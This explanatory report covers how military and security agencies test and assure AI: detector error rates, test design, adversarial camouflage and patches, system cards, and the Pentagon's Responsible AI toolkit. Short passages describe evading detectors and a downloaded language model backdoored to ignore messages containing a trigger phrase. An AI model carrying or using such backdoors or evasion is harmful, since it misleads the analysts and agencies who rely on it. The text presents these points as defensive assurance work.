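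A physical measurement of the image doesn't always predict which conditions will be hard for a detector. At the worst level, simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, but one detector found 39 per cent of people through the smoke and only 6 per cent through the dust. A team that tested this detector in smoke and then claimed to have covered "low contrast" would overestimate how well it finds people in dust.

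### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose the air force relaxes its limit and accepts software that finds 95 per cent of vehicles but raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of empty tiles. The software examines 100,000 tiles over ten years of drops.

| | Tiles | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| With a vehicle | 100 | 95 |
| Empty | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts, or about 4.5 per cent, are correct, although both error rates seem low. There are 999 empty tiles for every tile with a vehicle, so even a small error rate on empty tiles produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

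Even if the software found every vehicle, the share of correct alerts would rise only to 4.8 per cent. Almost half the alerts would be correct if it still found 95 per cent of vehicles but raised false alarms on only 0.1 per cent of empty tiles. A buyer who compared products by detection rate alone would therefore overlook the false alarm rate, which has much more effect on how many of the alerts analysts receive are correct.

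The rate per tile also does not show how often a drop is affected. Each site has 50 tiles, so if the errors are independent, an empty site has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The analyst will therefore have something to check before most drops.

This problem occurs in real searches. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes earlier work on colour images from a police search over forest. Software that looked for anything unusual in those images had a precision below 3.5 per cent, meaning fewer than one alert in 28 was correct.

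Testers often use a set in which half the image tiles contain a vehicle, because it saves time. With the same error rates, 98 per cent of alerts in that test would be correct. The detection and false-alarm rates can still be sound, but the share of correct alerts applies only where half of all tiles contain vehicles.

### Which images count

The formula for n treats every image as a separate random draw from future use. Aerial photographs often aren't independent, because a drone takes many pictures of the same scene. Suppose the 299 test images show only 13 trucks, each photographed 23 times within a few seconds. If the software finds a truck in one frame, it will probably find it in the next 22. In the extreme case, the testers have 13 independent results instead of 299. With 13 results and no misses, they can claim only that the miss rate is below about 21 per cent.

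Near-identical frames can also leak from training into testing. If developers shuffle all the frames from a flight before dividing them between the two, the software is tested on trucks that were already in its training data. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* warns against this and reports results on unseen recordings, because a search drone flies over new ground. Vinaykumar and Kamasani kept each group of related video frames entirely in training or entirely in testing. An auditor can check this by asking for a list of flights instead of a count of images.

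The images must also resemble the ones the air force will take. Trucks parked neatly on an airfield in good weather are easier to find than a van under a tree. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because with 10,000 pictures of the airfield the testers would know the miss rate there very precisely but little about the camps.

Ashmore and colleagues note that verification data may include cases chosen to demonstrate a particular point. For example, a tester might add 50 pictures of vehicles half under trees. These can expose a weakness, but testers should report the results separately from those for the random sample. If they mix the two, the miss rate will apply to a place with far more trees than the real sites.

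### An opponent who chooses the images

A militia that wants to seize the food could hide trucks beside the drop site. Suppose the software always misses vehicles under one unusual pattern of net, and one vehicle in 1,000 has this net during the test. A random sample of 299 vehicles would include no vehicles with this net 74 per cent of the time, so the software would usually pass if it finds everything else. If the militia then discovers the weakness and puts the net over all its trucks, the software will miss every one of them.

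The arithmetic was correct, and the test images may have been representative at the time, but the militia has since changed the population they were drawn from. More random tests would help only a little, because testers would need 2,995 images for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those nets, and the militia could switch to something rarer still.

In robustness testing, testers deliberately look for such weaknesses. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the EU's AI law, a claim of robustness has to specify which aspect of performance stays stable and under what disturbance. "Robust to bad weather" specifies neither, so the air force could instead claim that the miss rate stays below 5 per cent until dust has halved the image's contrast, and that the software then warns the analyst that it can't be relied on. Testers can check both parts. For example, if 59 unusable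 images in a row each triggered a warning, that would support a warning rate above 95 per cent.

The warning matters because, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out, an operator can spot a badly placed box, but a picture without boxes looks the same whether the ground is empty or the software has missed everybody on it. A simple check of each image's brightness would catch many of the worst cases. *Measuring Robustness*, a card from the AI Knowledge Tree, similarly recommends a fallback such as a safe mode or referral to a human operator.

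Retraining is a less dependable remedy. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors on moderately darkened images, the detectors found between 6 and 19 per cent of people at the darkest level, where they had found none before. Some detectors got worse in other conditions, and the gain didn't carry over to real night images.

Unlike the weather, an opponent reacts to the software, so the air force also needs people who will try to defeat it. The US Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems (2025) recommends different methods for testing average and worst-case performance. Conventional test plans sample selected points and assume that behaviour changes smoothly between them. Aircraft mostly do behave smoothly, and engineers can use physics to predict where they won't, such as near the speed of sound. Testers have no comparable theory for predicting where a learned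 model will suddenly fail. The guidebook therefore suggests a sequential search, in which testers use each result to choose the next test.

For the vehicle detector, a team might start by covering a truck with a plain green net, see which part still triggers a mark, and cover that part next. Researchers also design printed patches that help a car evade a detector. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences against these patches, measures how far a patch lowers the detector's confidence in each car. The air force should also count how many cars the detector misses, because if a patch reduces confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 and the software marks everything above 0.5, it will still mark the car for the analyst.

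The result of such a search is harder to summarise than a miss rate. If the team hides a truck in 25 out of 30 attempts, it has shown that the weakness exists and that the trick works reliably, but not how likely the militia is to discover it. If the team finds nothing, a more skilled opponent might still succeed. The report should state how long the team searched, how many attempts it made and whether it could examine the model itself. A risk owner can then compare that effort with what the militia could manage.

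Dong and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence by estimating how often a model errs on slight variations of an input, then weighting the results by how often users will meet inputs of that kind. This estimates everyday reliability better than a test score alone because it also reveals where the model is right by a narrow margin. But the weights come from expected use, and the militia can change them overnight. The air force would need to recalculate with the attack included, or set a separate limit for it.

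### Testing the analyst and the software together

Suppose the software finds 95 per cent of vehicles on its own, and an analyst who searches every tile without it finds 90 per cent. These two figures don't determine how well the analyst and the software will do together.

If the analyst looks only at marked tiles and recognises 90 per cent of the vehicles there, the analyst and detector together will find 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent, which is worse than either alone. If the analyst searches every tile independently and the team acts on a detection by either one, they could find 99.5 per cent, because both would have to miss the same vehicle. This assumes that their errors are unrelated, but a van in deep shadow is hard for both to detect, so the real figure would be lower.

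The low share of correct alerts makes the first arrangement riskier, because analysts may grow careless about false alarms, as the gearbox mechanics might. An analyst who trusts the software too much may also stop looking at unmarked tiles, where any missed vehicle will be.

The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to involve users in testing, including after developers retrain a model. It also says that training should include unusual cases that force people to go back to working without the AI. The US Department of Defense tells testers to evaluate how well people and AI perform as a team. Writing about autonomous weapons, Nathan Wood similarly objects to critics who judge reliability from the weapon alone, because armed forces use it within a larger organisation. Good procedures can catch a detector's errors, but the air force has to show that they do. A hurried analyst can also make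 a good detector less useful.

A fair trial would compare software alone, analysts alone, and analysts with the software on the same sites. Different analysts should see each site with and without the software's marks, so that nobody remembers the answer. The trial also has to keep vehicles rare. At one vehicle per 1,000 tiles, a trial with 299 vehicles would need 299,000 tiles and produce about 6,260 alerts. Checking the alerts at ten seconds each would take 17 hours, which several analysts could share. Searching all the tiles without the software, at three seconds each, would take about 250 hours, so the air force might test the analysts working alone on a smaller sample and accept a less precise result.

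It would also need several analysts in each group, because three hundred results from one excellent analyst are weak evidence of how well others would perform.

### Numbers, documents and names

Most of the numbers in this example come from safety, robustness and fairness. Testers can count missed vehicles, successful attacks and false alarms at each site, but somebody still has to decide what the counts mean. If the false-alarm rate is 2.8 per cent for towns and 1 per cent for farms, both meet the limit, but towns will lose more drops. The ethics manager could accept the gap, ask for better training data or give the analysts more time on images of towns.

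The evidence for transparency is mainly documents. The US Department of Defense recommends adding a data card to the model card, to record where the training data came from and how developers processed it. For the vehicle detector, the model card should state the miss rate at dusk beside the one for daylight. Complete documents can still confuse analysts, so the air force also tests the analysts' understanding. It might show them a dim image with no vehicles marked and ask whether the ground is clear, where the correct answer is that the software can't determine this.

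Transparency can also be partly measured. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* suggests measuring how explainable a piece of information is by how well it helps answer questions agreed in advance. This is useful if the questions are those analysts actually ask.

Accountability depends on named people. The US Department of Defense says that accountability for using AI is "not a T&E function", meaning that test and evaluation staff can't establish it. They can inform the person who decides and time how long it takes to switch the software off. An auditor has to check the rest by other means, such as picking 20 past drops and asking for the photographs, the software version, the marks, the analyst's decision and the name of the approving official.

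If 19 of the 20 files are complete, the rate is 95 per cent, but the auditor shouldn't treat it like a detection rate, because the missing file might be the one for the drop on which somebody died. The auditor also needs to know whether the official had the authority to approve the system and had seen the dusk results. If the official saw only the 2.3 per cent average, the signature would complete the form but wouldn't show that anyone had accepted the real risk.

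### Who chooses the measures

The air force could have followed all these procedures with a threshold of 80 per cent instead of 99. Louise Yorke of University College London examined how much freedom official rules leave over such choices in civilian public services. Her November 2026 study, *Beyond accuracy*, began with the GPT-4o experiment on 1,200 parliamentary questions. The eight configurations differed in features such as the model's instructions and examples. Each check revealed something that an accuracy score would have hidden, and each has a counterpart for the vehicle detector.

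| Check | Result | Question for the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one configuration five times | Two runs disagreed on 2.78 per cent of labels on average; 65 questions changed label at least once | Does the same photograph always get the same marks? |
| Compare eight configurations | Accuracy was 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, but 24.3 per cent of questions received different labels | After an update with the same score, does the software miss different vehicles? |
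| Compare with human labels | On 191 questions, all eight agreed with each other but not with the human label | Do two versions of the software share the same blind spot? |
| Drop questions on which configurations disagreed | Accuracy of the default configuration rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, with no label changed | Did testers leave out blurred photographs? |
| Send answers below a fixed score to a person | The share sent ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent | How many tiles will the analyst have to check? |

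The fourth result should worry an auditor most, because a tester can produce it without doing anything obviously wrong. Removing disputed questions also removes many of the hard ones, even though it looks like ordinary data cleaning. The last result is less certain because the 0.9 per cent figure came from a configuration in which the model reasoned before answering. For such configurations, the study may have read the score before the model reached its final answer. The experiment also used only one model and one task, and the five repeats took place about five months after the main runs, so the size of the differences may not carry over to other systems.

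The choice of configuration affected individual labels more than the overall ranking of topics. The same five topics were the most common in all eight configurations, although the top two swapped places in three of them. Whether a quarter of labels changing is a serious problem therefore depends on the use. It might not matter to a historian counting topics, but it would matter to an analyst who needs to know whether a particular tile contains a truck.

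Yorke then read 37 current documents on AI assurance, 19 from British public bodies and 18 from EU institutions, none of them defence directives. Both groups left important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test against suitable measures and probabilistic thresholds, which the providers choose and define beforehand. Under British guidance, public bodies should find objective measures, but the guidance doesn't prescribe a common one. One British framework gives an example threshold: reviewers should find more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable.

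That freedom is reasonable up to a point, because a central office could not set one miss rate that suits both software that sorts parliamentary questions and software that clears drop zones. Yorke accepts that people who know the task may be best placed to choose, but wants them to justify their choices and report what they left out of the test.

With a threshold of 80 per cent, the air force would miss two vehicles a year instead of one every ten years. *Measuring Reliability*, a card from the AI Knowledge Tree, requires AI that replaces people to be at least as reliable as they were. If analysts without the software miss 10 per cent of vehicles, a detector that finds only 80 per cent fails this minimum requirement. The air force's limit of 1 per cent missed is much stricter, and was derived from the number of accidents it was prepared to risk. It can put that reasoning in the contract,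 along with the eight conditions and the number of images for each, before any supplier has a result to defend.

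## System cards for AI bought by British security agencies

An air force can test a vehicle detector on its own photographs, but the tests won't show where the supplier got its training images or who else has a copy of the model. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) proposes a way for British security agencies to get this kind of information from suppliers and judge it.

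Third-party AI is AI that is at least partly designed, developed or deployed outside the organisation that uses it. It includes systems an agency builds with a contractor and free models its engineers download. One product may combine a dataset from one company, a model from another and computing power from a third, so even the seller may not know everything about it. A government interviewee said the "biggest issue" was data provenance, the record of where data came from. Without that record, an agency can't rule out that somebody planted misleading examples in the training data.

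Between June and September 2023, the two Alan Turing Institute researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. This was a good way to learn what buyers and suppliers wanted, but it couldn't show whether a new form would improve decisions.

They define assurance as the processes for evaluating and communicating, throughout a system's life, how far it meets three conditions:

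- It does everything it is supposed to do and nothing it shouldn't.
- It complies with the organisation's values and with established ethical principles.
- It is legal and suits the specific use.

Under the first condition in the full report, the system must do everything "it says it is going to do". *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), a shorter policy brief, changes this to everything "the supplier says". The second version is easier to check, because a buyer can hold a supplier to a written statement. But a supplier could pass by promising very little, so the agency also needs its own requirements.

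The framework has four parts: a system card that records the evidence, guidance on what evidence is good enough, staff with the skills to review it, and contract terms that require suppliers to share it.

### Why a card

Powell and Oswald compared three ways of documenting AI. Model cards are short and familiar to developers, but they rarely separate claims from evidence, and suppliers tend to use them to pitch their products. The system cards that technology companies had published covered more but had little structure. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, for example, was long and free-form, so a reader could be convinced by the evidence in it without noticing what was missing. Structured arguments, like those in the York guidance, tie evidence to claims, but they take a lot of work and each has its own layout, which makes products hard to compare.

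The proposed card has a fixed list of instructions, with a column for evidence on each one. Reviewers can easily see where evidence is missing and compare two suppliers' cards.

The drawback of the fixed list is that it contains much less of the argument. Powell and Oswald recommend using the completed card as the assurance case, but it has no field for assumptions or counter-evidence, and only the ethics section requires an explanation of how the evidence supports the goal. A supplier could fill in every cell truthfully without showing that the system is good enough to use, and reviewers would then have to work out for themselves whether it is.

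### The six parts

In an invented example, an agency wants software that reads messages the agency has lawfully obtained and flags any that may concern a planned attack. Analysts would read the flagged messages first. A company already sells similar software to social media firms.

The card begins with a summary for busy senior officials. The agency describes the system and its purpose, and says how much of the agency's work would depend on the system. It also names the people who will fill in the card and, separately, those who will assess it. The supplier provides contacts and licence details. Reviewers may mark later parts red, amber or green.

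The agency completes the part on mission and legal compliance without the supplier. It states who will use the software, how often and for what, and which uses are prohibited. It must also state that the company designed the software for social media, and explain why the software is better than non-AI options such as keyword search. The agency then sets out its legal powers, any limits in its warrants, and whether it might need to use the results in court. This part also covers the licence, which may restrict how the agency uses the software. Such restrictions have since caused disputes in the United States.

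The supplier and the agency both document the supply chain. They name the organisation responsible for each stage of the system's life, or the department if the organisation has more than 100 people, and give a contact for each. For sensitive uses, at least one contributor from the supplier should ideally have security clearance. The supplier then states where the data, hardware, computing power and models came from and explains how it combined them. The agency can add reports from its own visits, the supplier's answers to a questionnaire on data collection, and an assessment of whether the supplier's other customers are a security concern.

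The supplier provides performance test results and explains its choice of measures. The agency will usually need to run its own tests too, because the supplier can't fully reproduce the conditions of use. The results should include precision, the share of flagged messages that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant messages that the software flags. Powell and Oswald want both figures at several settings of the software, along with results for different groups of people and for unfamiliar inputs.

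Security evidence can include reports of simulated attacks, compliance with official guidance and a list of remaining weaknesses. The researchers accept that their framework is weak here. Interviewees wanted far more research on AI security.

The ethics part covers fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy. These headings come from GCHQ and are placeholders until the security agencies agree on a common set of principles. GCHQ divides fairness into fairness of data, design and outcome. For example, the message software could pass on fairness of data but fail on fairness of outcome if the company trained it on equal numbers of messages in two languages and it still flagged far more innocent messages in one language than in the other.

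The last part covers recurring requirements. The agency describes how it trains users, how they can report errors, and when it will review the card. The supplier says when it expects to update or retrain the system, and each update requires a change to the card. To use the software for a new purpose, the agency must at least revisit the card and may have to start again.

Powell and Oswald's main rule is that evidence must support every claim. For the message software, the difference might look like this:

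| Part | Weak entry | Stronger entry |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Every part is green | Each colour has a reason and the assessor's name |
| Mission and law | "Analysts will save time" | A trial against the present keyword search, and the warrant conditions that apply |
| Supply chain | "We source data responsibly" | A list of datasets with their licences, and a report from a site visit |
| Performance | 94 per cent accuracy on English social media posts | Precision and recall on the agency's own messages, in each language |
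| Security | A certificate that doesn't cover this version | A report of simulated attacks on this version, including those that worked |
| Ethics | The company's statement of values | The share of innocent messages flagged in each language, with reasons for any gap |
| Recurring requirements | A date for the next review | A date, a log of errors that analysts reported, and the action taken on each |

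The accuracy figure is weak because the posts differ from the agency's messages and because accuracy is a poor measure when relevant messages are rare. If one message in 1,000 concerns an attack, software that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

### Deciding what evidence is good enough

Powell and Oswald reject requiring the same tests for every system because fairness and similar qualities are hard to reduce to a standard score, and staff might run the tests without asking whether they suit the system. Using the same tests would make products easy to compare, however, and letting suppliers choose from the hundreds of methods available would leave everyone confused.

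The proposed compromise is a short list of methods approved for national security, with advice on choosing between them and some completed system cards as examples. The choice would depend partly on when the agency became involved. If it helped to design the message software, it could insist on a security standard from the start, but if it bought a finished product, it could test the product by attacking it.

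Powell and Oswald left this guidance for others to write. They also set no thresholds, although interviewees told them that deciding how much risk to accept was a key issue. They ask whether a supplier's refusal to reveal its training data should be a red flag in national security, but don't answer. Until an agency answers, a supplier can't know whether it will lose the contract by leaving that cell blank.

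### Reviewers and contracts

Reviewing a card takes technical, legal and ethical knowledge, so one person is unlikely to be able to do it alone. One interviewee suggested a board of specialists to advise a senior officer. Another thought people close to the operation would make the best judgements. Both kinds of expert are scarce, and a board may not have time to look at every system. Its members may also be reluctant to take responsibility for a system that none of them fully understands.

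Interviewees generally didn't see independent oversight bodies as an essential part of assurance. That leaves agencies open to the charge of "marking your own homework favourably", as one person from industry put it. Powell and Oswald suggest checks elsewhere in the public sector and secondments from industry. A seconded expert would help with the shortage of skills, but the agency would need to make sure the expert wasn't assessing a former employer or its competitor.

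GCHQ's *Model Card Lifecycle Review*, part of the instructions for its Bailo software, tells model owners to review their cards periodically, which helps keep the facts up to date. These reviews don't replace the separate assessor that Powell and Oswald want, because an owner who missed a problem once may well miss it again.

Reviewers can only assess the information they receive. A police lawyer told the researchers that "contract is king", and they list contract terms that would secure much of the missing information.

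| What the agency needs to know | Contract term |
|---|---|
| How the supplier built and tested the system | A right to audits and spot checks, including by an independent third party |
| What is in code or models that the supplier keeps secret | Access through a trusted intermediary or secure setting |
| Where the data came from | Records of the source of each dataset |
| What caused a failure | A duty to report and repair faults, and to keep a dated copy of the system when harm occurs |
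| Who else uses the product | Disclosure of customers who may raise security concerns |
| What happens to the agency's data | Limits on using it to improve the supplier's product |
| Why the system produced a particular result | A duty to explain individual results, including for legal proceedings |

Amsterdam's city government and the European Commission have published standard clauses that agencies could borrow from, though lawyers would have to adapt them to English law.

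A supplier that won't disclose something may offer a warranty instead, such as a promise that it collected its data lawfully. Powell and Oswald think this could sometimes help, but warn that incomplete knowledge may not be acceptable in national security. A warranty might get the agency its money back after a failure, but it would not help an analyst decide beforehand whether to trust the software.

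Contract terms also depend on bargaining power. A small firm that needs the work may agree to all seven, while a multinational with many other customers can refuse. A supplier that agrees still can't hand over records that its subcontractors never kept.

### When there is no supplier to ask

When the agency has no relationship with the developer, Powell and Oswald say it must collect and assess all the evidence itself. In the invented example, this would apply if the agency's engineers instead downloaded a free language model and adapted it to flag messages.

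The part on mission and law hardly changes, because the agency would have completed it alone anyway. The supply chain part is much harder to complete. The developer says on its website only that it trained the model on "public web data". The engineers can record which version they downloaded, check that nobody altered the file in transit, and document the data they added themselves. They can't find out what was in the original training data, so they should write "unknown" in that cell.

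The engineers can test performance as thoroughly as they could for a paid product. Secret messages are especially useful for this because they are unlikely to have been in the training data, so the model probably hasn't memorised the answers. The engineers can also run the model on isolated computers, which stops it sending messages back to its developer. But somebody could have trained it to ignore any message containing a particular phrase, and the engineers would probably discover this only if they happened to test that phrase.

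To check fairness, they can compare the results for different languages, as before. Monitoring takes more work because no supplier will report faults, so someone at the agency has to watch for new versions and for other users' reports of weaknesses. A separate team should assess the card, since the engineers who adapted the model also produced nearly all the evidence for the card.

Powell and Oswald tell agencies to fill in the supply chain part as far as possible and then decide whether they can accept the residual risk, which depends on how they will use the model. If analysts will eventually read every message and the model only changes the order, a missed message is delayed, and the agency might accept an unknown origin. If the agency plans to delete unflagged messages unread, a hidden trigger in the model could cause the only warning of an attack to be deleted, and the unknown origin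 would be a good reason to refuse the model.

### What the card can add to a legal test

British agencies must consider whether an intrusion into people's privacy is necessary and proportionate. Powell and Oswald say assurance can supply facts about data and results that help show how intrusive a system is, though they don't work through specific laws, such as the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

For example, if a card gives performance figures for only one setting, the agency can't see the trade-off between finding more relevant messages and reading fewer irrelevant ones. Suppose the agency has 50,000 messages, of which 50 concern a planned attack. At a sensitive setting, the software flags 48 of the 50, along with 1,000 others. At a stricter setting, it flags 40 of the 50 and only 100 others. The sensitive setting finds eight more relevant messages, but analysts also read 900 more private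 messages that have nothing to do with an attack. That may be proportionate if an attack is expected within hours, but harder to justify in a routine search.

The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from the Technology Advisory Panel of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), shows how a reviewer might use such facts. According to IPCO, the panel advises the commissioner and the judicial commissioners on changing technology, but it makes no decisions and can't bind them. The aid lists questions about four stages: the concept, the model's development, its operation, and the use of its results. The panel expects the information about development to come from "the model card and warrantry".

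Several of the questions match fields on the system card. For example, when a third party supplies data or a trained model, the panel asks what assurances exist about the data's origin and the supplier's competence. It also asks whether data could leak back to the supplier when an agency adapts a model in-house.

The card has no field for whether more intrusion during training could lead to less during operation. If staff read and labelled 10,000 real messages, for example, the software might learn to flag fewer innocent messages. Comparing the two intrusions would require both the number of messages staff read for training and the number they expect to read later.

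The panel says that its aid is not the legal test of proportionality. A completed card doesn't replace that test either. The card can show that the sensitive setting exposes 900 more messages, but somebody with legal authority has to decide whether the threat justifies exposing them. Powell and Oswald add that the card could become evidence in a later inquiry, which gives staff a reason to record what they didn't know at the time.

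### A framework without a published trial

Powell and Oswald wanted agencies and suppliers to try the card on real systems immediately, in place of their model cards. No trial appears to have been published by early December 2026. An agency may have run one in secret, but outsiders couldn't learn from it.

Nobody has shown how much work the card takes. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, a summary on a government website, describes the stages as streamlined and says they "should be straightforward to implement". It also acknowledges that the approach needs "significant organisational capacity" and that suppliers may be reluctant to share everything. An agency short of reviewers could find the stages hard to implement, and it would have little outside help because the British market is immature, as Karner and colleagues found.

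Interviewees warned that assurance easily becomes a rubber stamp. The card could make this worse, because a long, neatly completed form may look more convincing than a short one with the same gaps.

A fairly cheap trial could test this. An agency could take a product with known faults, give one team a model card and another the system card, and compare how many faults each team finds and how many hours it spends. Using several teams would help separate the effect of the card from the skill of the reviewers.

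### A prototype on two civilian systems

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States have tried a similar idea on real systems outside defence. Their process, described in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), has four tools: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions, a scoring table and a template for the final report.

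An assessor first identifies the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people it affects, then interviews them about every stage from idea to monitoring and collects data, code and documents. The scoring table has four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate scores for how people did the work and how it turned out. For instance, a team might consult users carefully and still produce software that doesn't fit their jobs.

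Kim and colleagues distinguish assurance from audit in three ways. In their terms, an audit examines outcomes, usually happens after deployment and looks for failures to comply. Assurance also examines the process, continues throughout the system's life and aims to help the organisation improve. Their definition of an audit borrows from accounting and is narrower than ISO's, which would cover much of what they call assurance.

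They tried the process on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They also gave six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

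The interviews uncovered problems that a test score would not have shown. A leader of the tagging project said it began because the company was eager to show that it was doing something with AI. Its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". Users disliked the tool in testing, and the company never deployed it. Powell and Oswald's card has a field for options without AI, which could help to catch this mistake if someone fills it in before the purchase.

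On the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and some interviewees struggled to remember or explain earlier decisions. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can do only one assessment, an early one may be the most useful, while the organisation is still deciding what problem AI should solve. For a security agency, an early assessment would also come before it signs a contract and loses much of its leverage over the supplier.

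The experts thought the process was thorough and easy to learn, but they had seen only a short presentation and were predicting how it would work. One could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. Three said the roles or stages would need to change for companies that use other firms' models, for example by adding the people who integrate a model into a larger system. A security agency buying AI would need the same change.

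The trial was also incomplete. The researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documents that their own process requires, so they tested the interviews much more than the assessment of outcomes. They had used the interviews about the tagging tool to help design the scoring table, so the housing tool was the fairer test. They also did not follow either system to see whether it improved. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

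### What would not carry over to secret work

The process works best when one assessor can speak to everyone involved. In an intelligence agency, the supplier's developers may not be allowed to know how analysts use the software, and the assessor would need clearance to hear from both groups. The assessor can't interview the people whose messages the software reads, because they mustn't know about it. Some of Powell and Oswald's interviewees suggested asking members of the public about a hypothetical case instead. Their answers could show what kinds of intrusion people find acceptable, but not whether this software had harmed anyone.

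Kim and colleagues also suggest studying whether publishing assurance reports regularly would put pressure on companies to improve. An agency could publish very little of such a report, so the pressure would have to come from ministers, commissioners or other officials who can see the full version.

Independence is easier to adapt, because Kim and colleagues count an assessor as a third party if they are outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Cleared staff from another department could meet that condition, and might also satisfy the interviewee who told Karner and colleagues that assurance entirely "outside of Crown control" would not be trustworthy.

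The lowest of the four overall grades, "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", may be the most useful for an agency to copy. With Powell and Oswald's card, reviewers have to decide what a blank cell means, and a busy board might treat it as a minor gap in an otherwise good card. A separate grade for inadequate access would let reviewers report that they were unable to judge the system, and a senior officer who still wanted to use it would have to approve it despite that finding.

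## The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme and its audit

In October 2026 GAO, the auditor for Congress, reported on Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for applying its ethical principles. No outside auditor appears to have published a review of how the equivalent programme, JSP 936, works in practice.

### From five principles to 64 lines of effort

In February 2020, the Secretary of Defense adopted the principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a 2022 paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls them "not quite sufficient" for putting responsible AI into practice in development, buying and operations.

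In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks added six priorities, which the Pentagon calls tenets:

- Governance: set up oversight, with clear policies and people who answer for results.
- Warfighter trust: train users, and test and monitor systems so that users have good reason to rely on them.
- Product and acquisition life cycle: develop tools and guidance for teams that build or buy AI.
- Requirements validation: write responsible AI into the requirements for systems.
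- Ecosystem: work with allies, companies and universities.
- Workforce: recruit, train and keep people with the right skills.

The principles describe properties a system should have, such as traceability and reliability. The tenets set out what the department has to organise, and there is no tenet for either property. An official can therefore report good progress on a tenet, for example by citing the number of staff trained, without knowing whether any particular system is traceable.

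The Pentagon's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* of June 2022 divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads on AI across the department, writes the guidance. The components, such as the Army or the Defense Intelligence Agency, do most of the work and have to find the staff and money for it. According to CDAO officials, one of the first lines of effort to be completed required each component to appoint a Responsible AI lead, a role similar to that of the British senior officers. A 2023 strategy then directed components to proceed according to "self-assessed maturity levels", so their pace depends partly on how they rate themselves.

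According to GAO, three CDAO branches have a role in this. The Responsible AI Division's job was to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers. The Policy Branch compares AI uses with existing rules to find gaps, and the Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from across the department. The Responsible AI Division was responsible for both speed and assurance, which can conflict, for example when a system fails a test a month before its release date.

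### Following traceability to a finished document

For a project team, the traceable principle eventually becomes a form to fill in.

| Step | What it adds for traceability |
|---|---|
| Principle, 2020 | Methods, data sources and documentation must be auditable |
| Tenet, 2021 | The department will develop tools and guidance for the whole life of an AI product |
| Lines of effort, 2022 | Named offices must produce those tools |
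| Toolkit, 2023 | A step called "Log for Traceability", with templates for data and model cards |
| Project | A completed data card and model card for one system |

CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* calls the toolkit the "cornerstone" of the 2022 plan. The toolkit is a website of questions, templates and more than 70 tools. Most of the tools are open-source, and CDAO lists them without endorsing them. A team works through six activities whose initials spell SHIELD.

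1. Set Foundations: identify the ethical, legal and technical issues that matter for this project.
2. Hone Operationalizations: turn them into things the team can measure.
3. Improve & Innovate: use suitable tools to reduce the risks.
4. Evaluate Status: check how far the system meets the aims.
5. Log for Traceability: record what the team did and found.
6. Detect via Continuous Monitoring: watch for problems in service.

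During this work the team writes Statements of Concern, which are short, factual descriptions of risks. If an American team were building the gearbox software, it might write, "Most recordings of cracked gearboxes come from one workshop, so the model may have learned to recognise that workshop's equipment." Engineers can plan a test for that, and a later reviewer can check whether they ran it. A separate guide to military AI risks helps teams find concerns they might otherwise miss.

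The toolkit also shows who should answer each question. It sorts people into those who do the work, those accountable for it, and those who support it, give advice or need to know the result. CDAO doesn't expect a programme manager to know every answer or to chase experts for them.

CDAO's slide deck *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* lists data cards, model cards and analyses of possible harms as the documents that make data sources, model limitations and risks traceable. CDAO's *Appendix 10. Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance* provides blank cards and a table showing who should fill in each field of the data card. The templates come from a 2022 study by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

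For the gearbox software, part of a completed data card might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | 1,200 vibration recordings from two Army workshops, 2021 to 2024 |
| Labels | Inspection reports; a second mechanic confirmed every crack |
| Processing | Engineers removed 85 recordings made with faulty sensors |
| Known gaps | No desert flights; one workshop supplied 70 per cent of the cracked examples |
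| Changes | Version 2 added 140 recordings in March 2025 |
| Contact | The data engineer's name |

An auditor could pick 20 of the 1,200 recordings and look for each one in the workshop's own log. If three were missing, the auditor would have found a traceability failure without running the model. An entry such as "Army maintenance data" would be too vague for this check.

In the toolkit, CDAO also asks teams how often they will add data and retrain the model, and tells them to update their concerns and cards as necessary.

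However, CDAO describes the toolkit as "a voluntary process", whereas JSP 936 requires teams to document where training data came from, subject to its tailoring clause. The Pentagon's card is the better form, but an auditor who finds it blank can report a breach only if a contract, requirement or other binding rule called for it.

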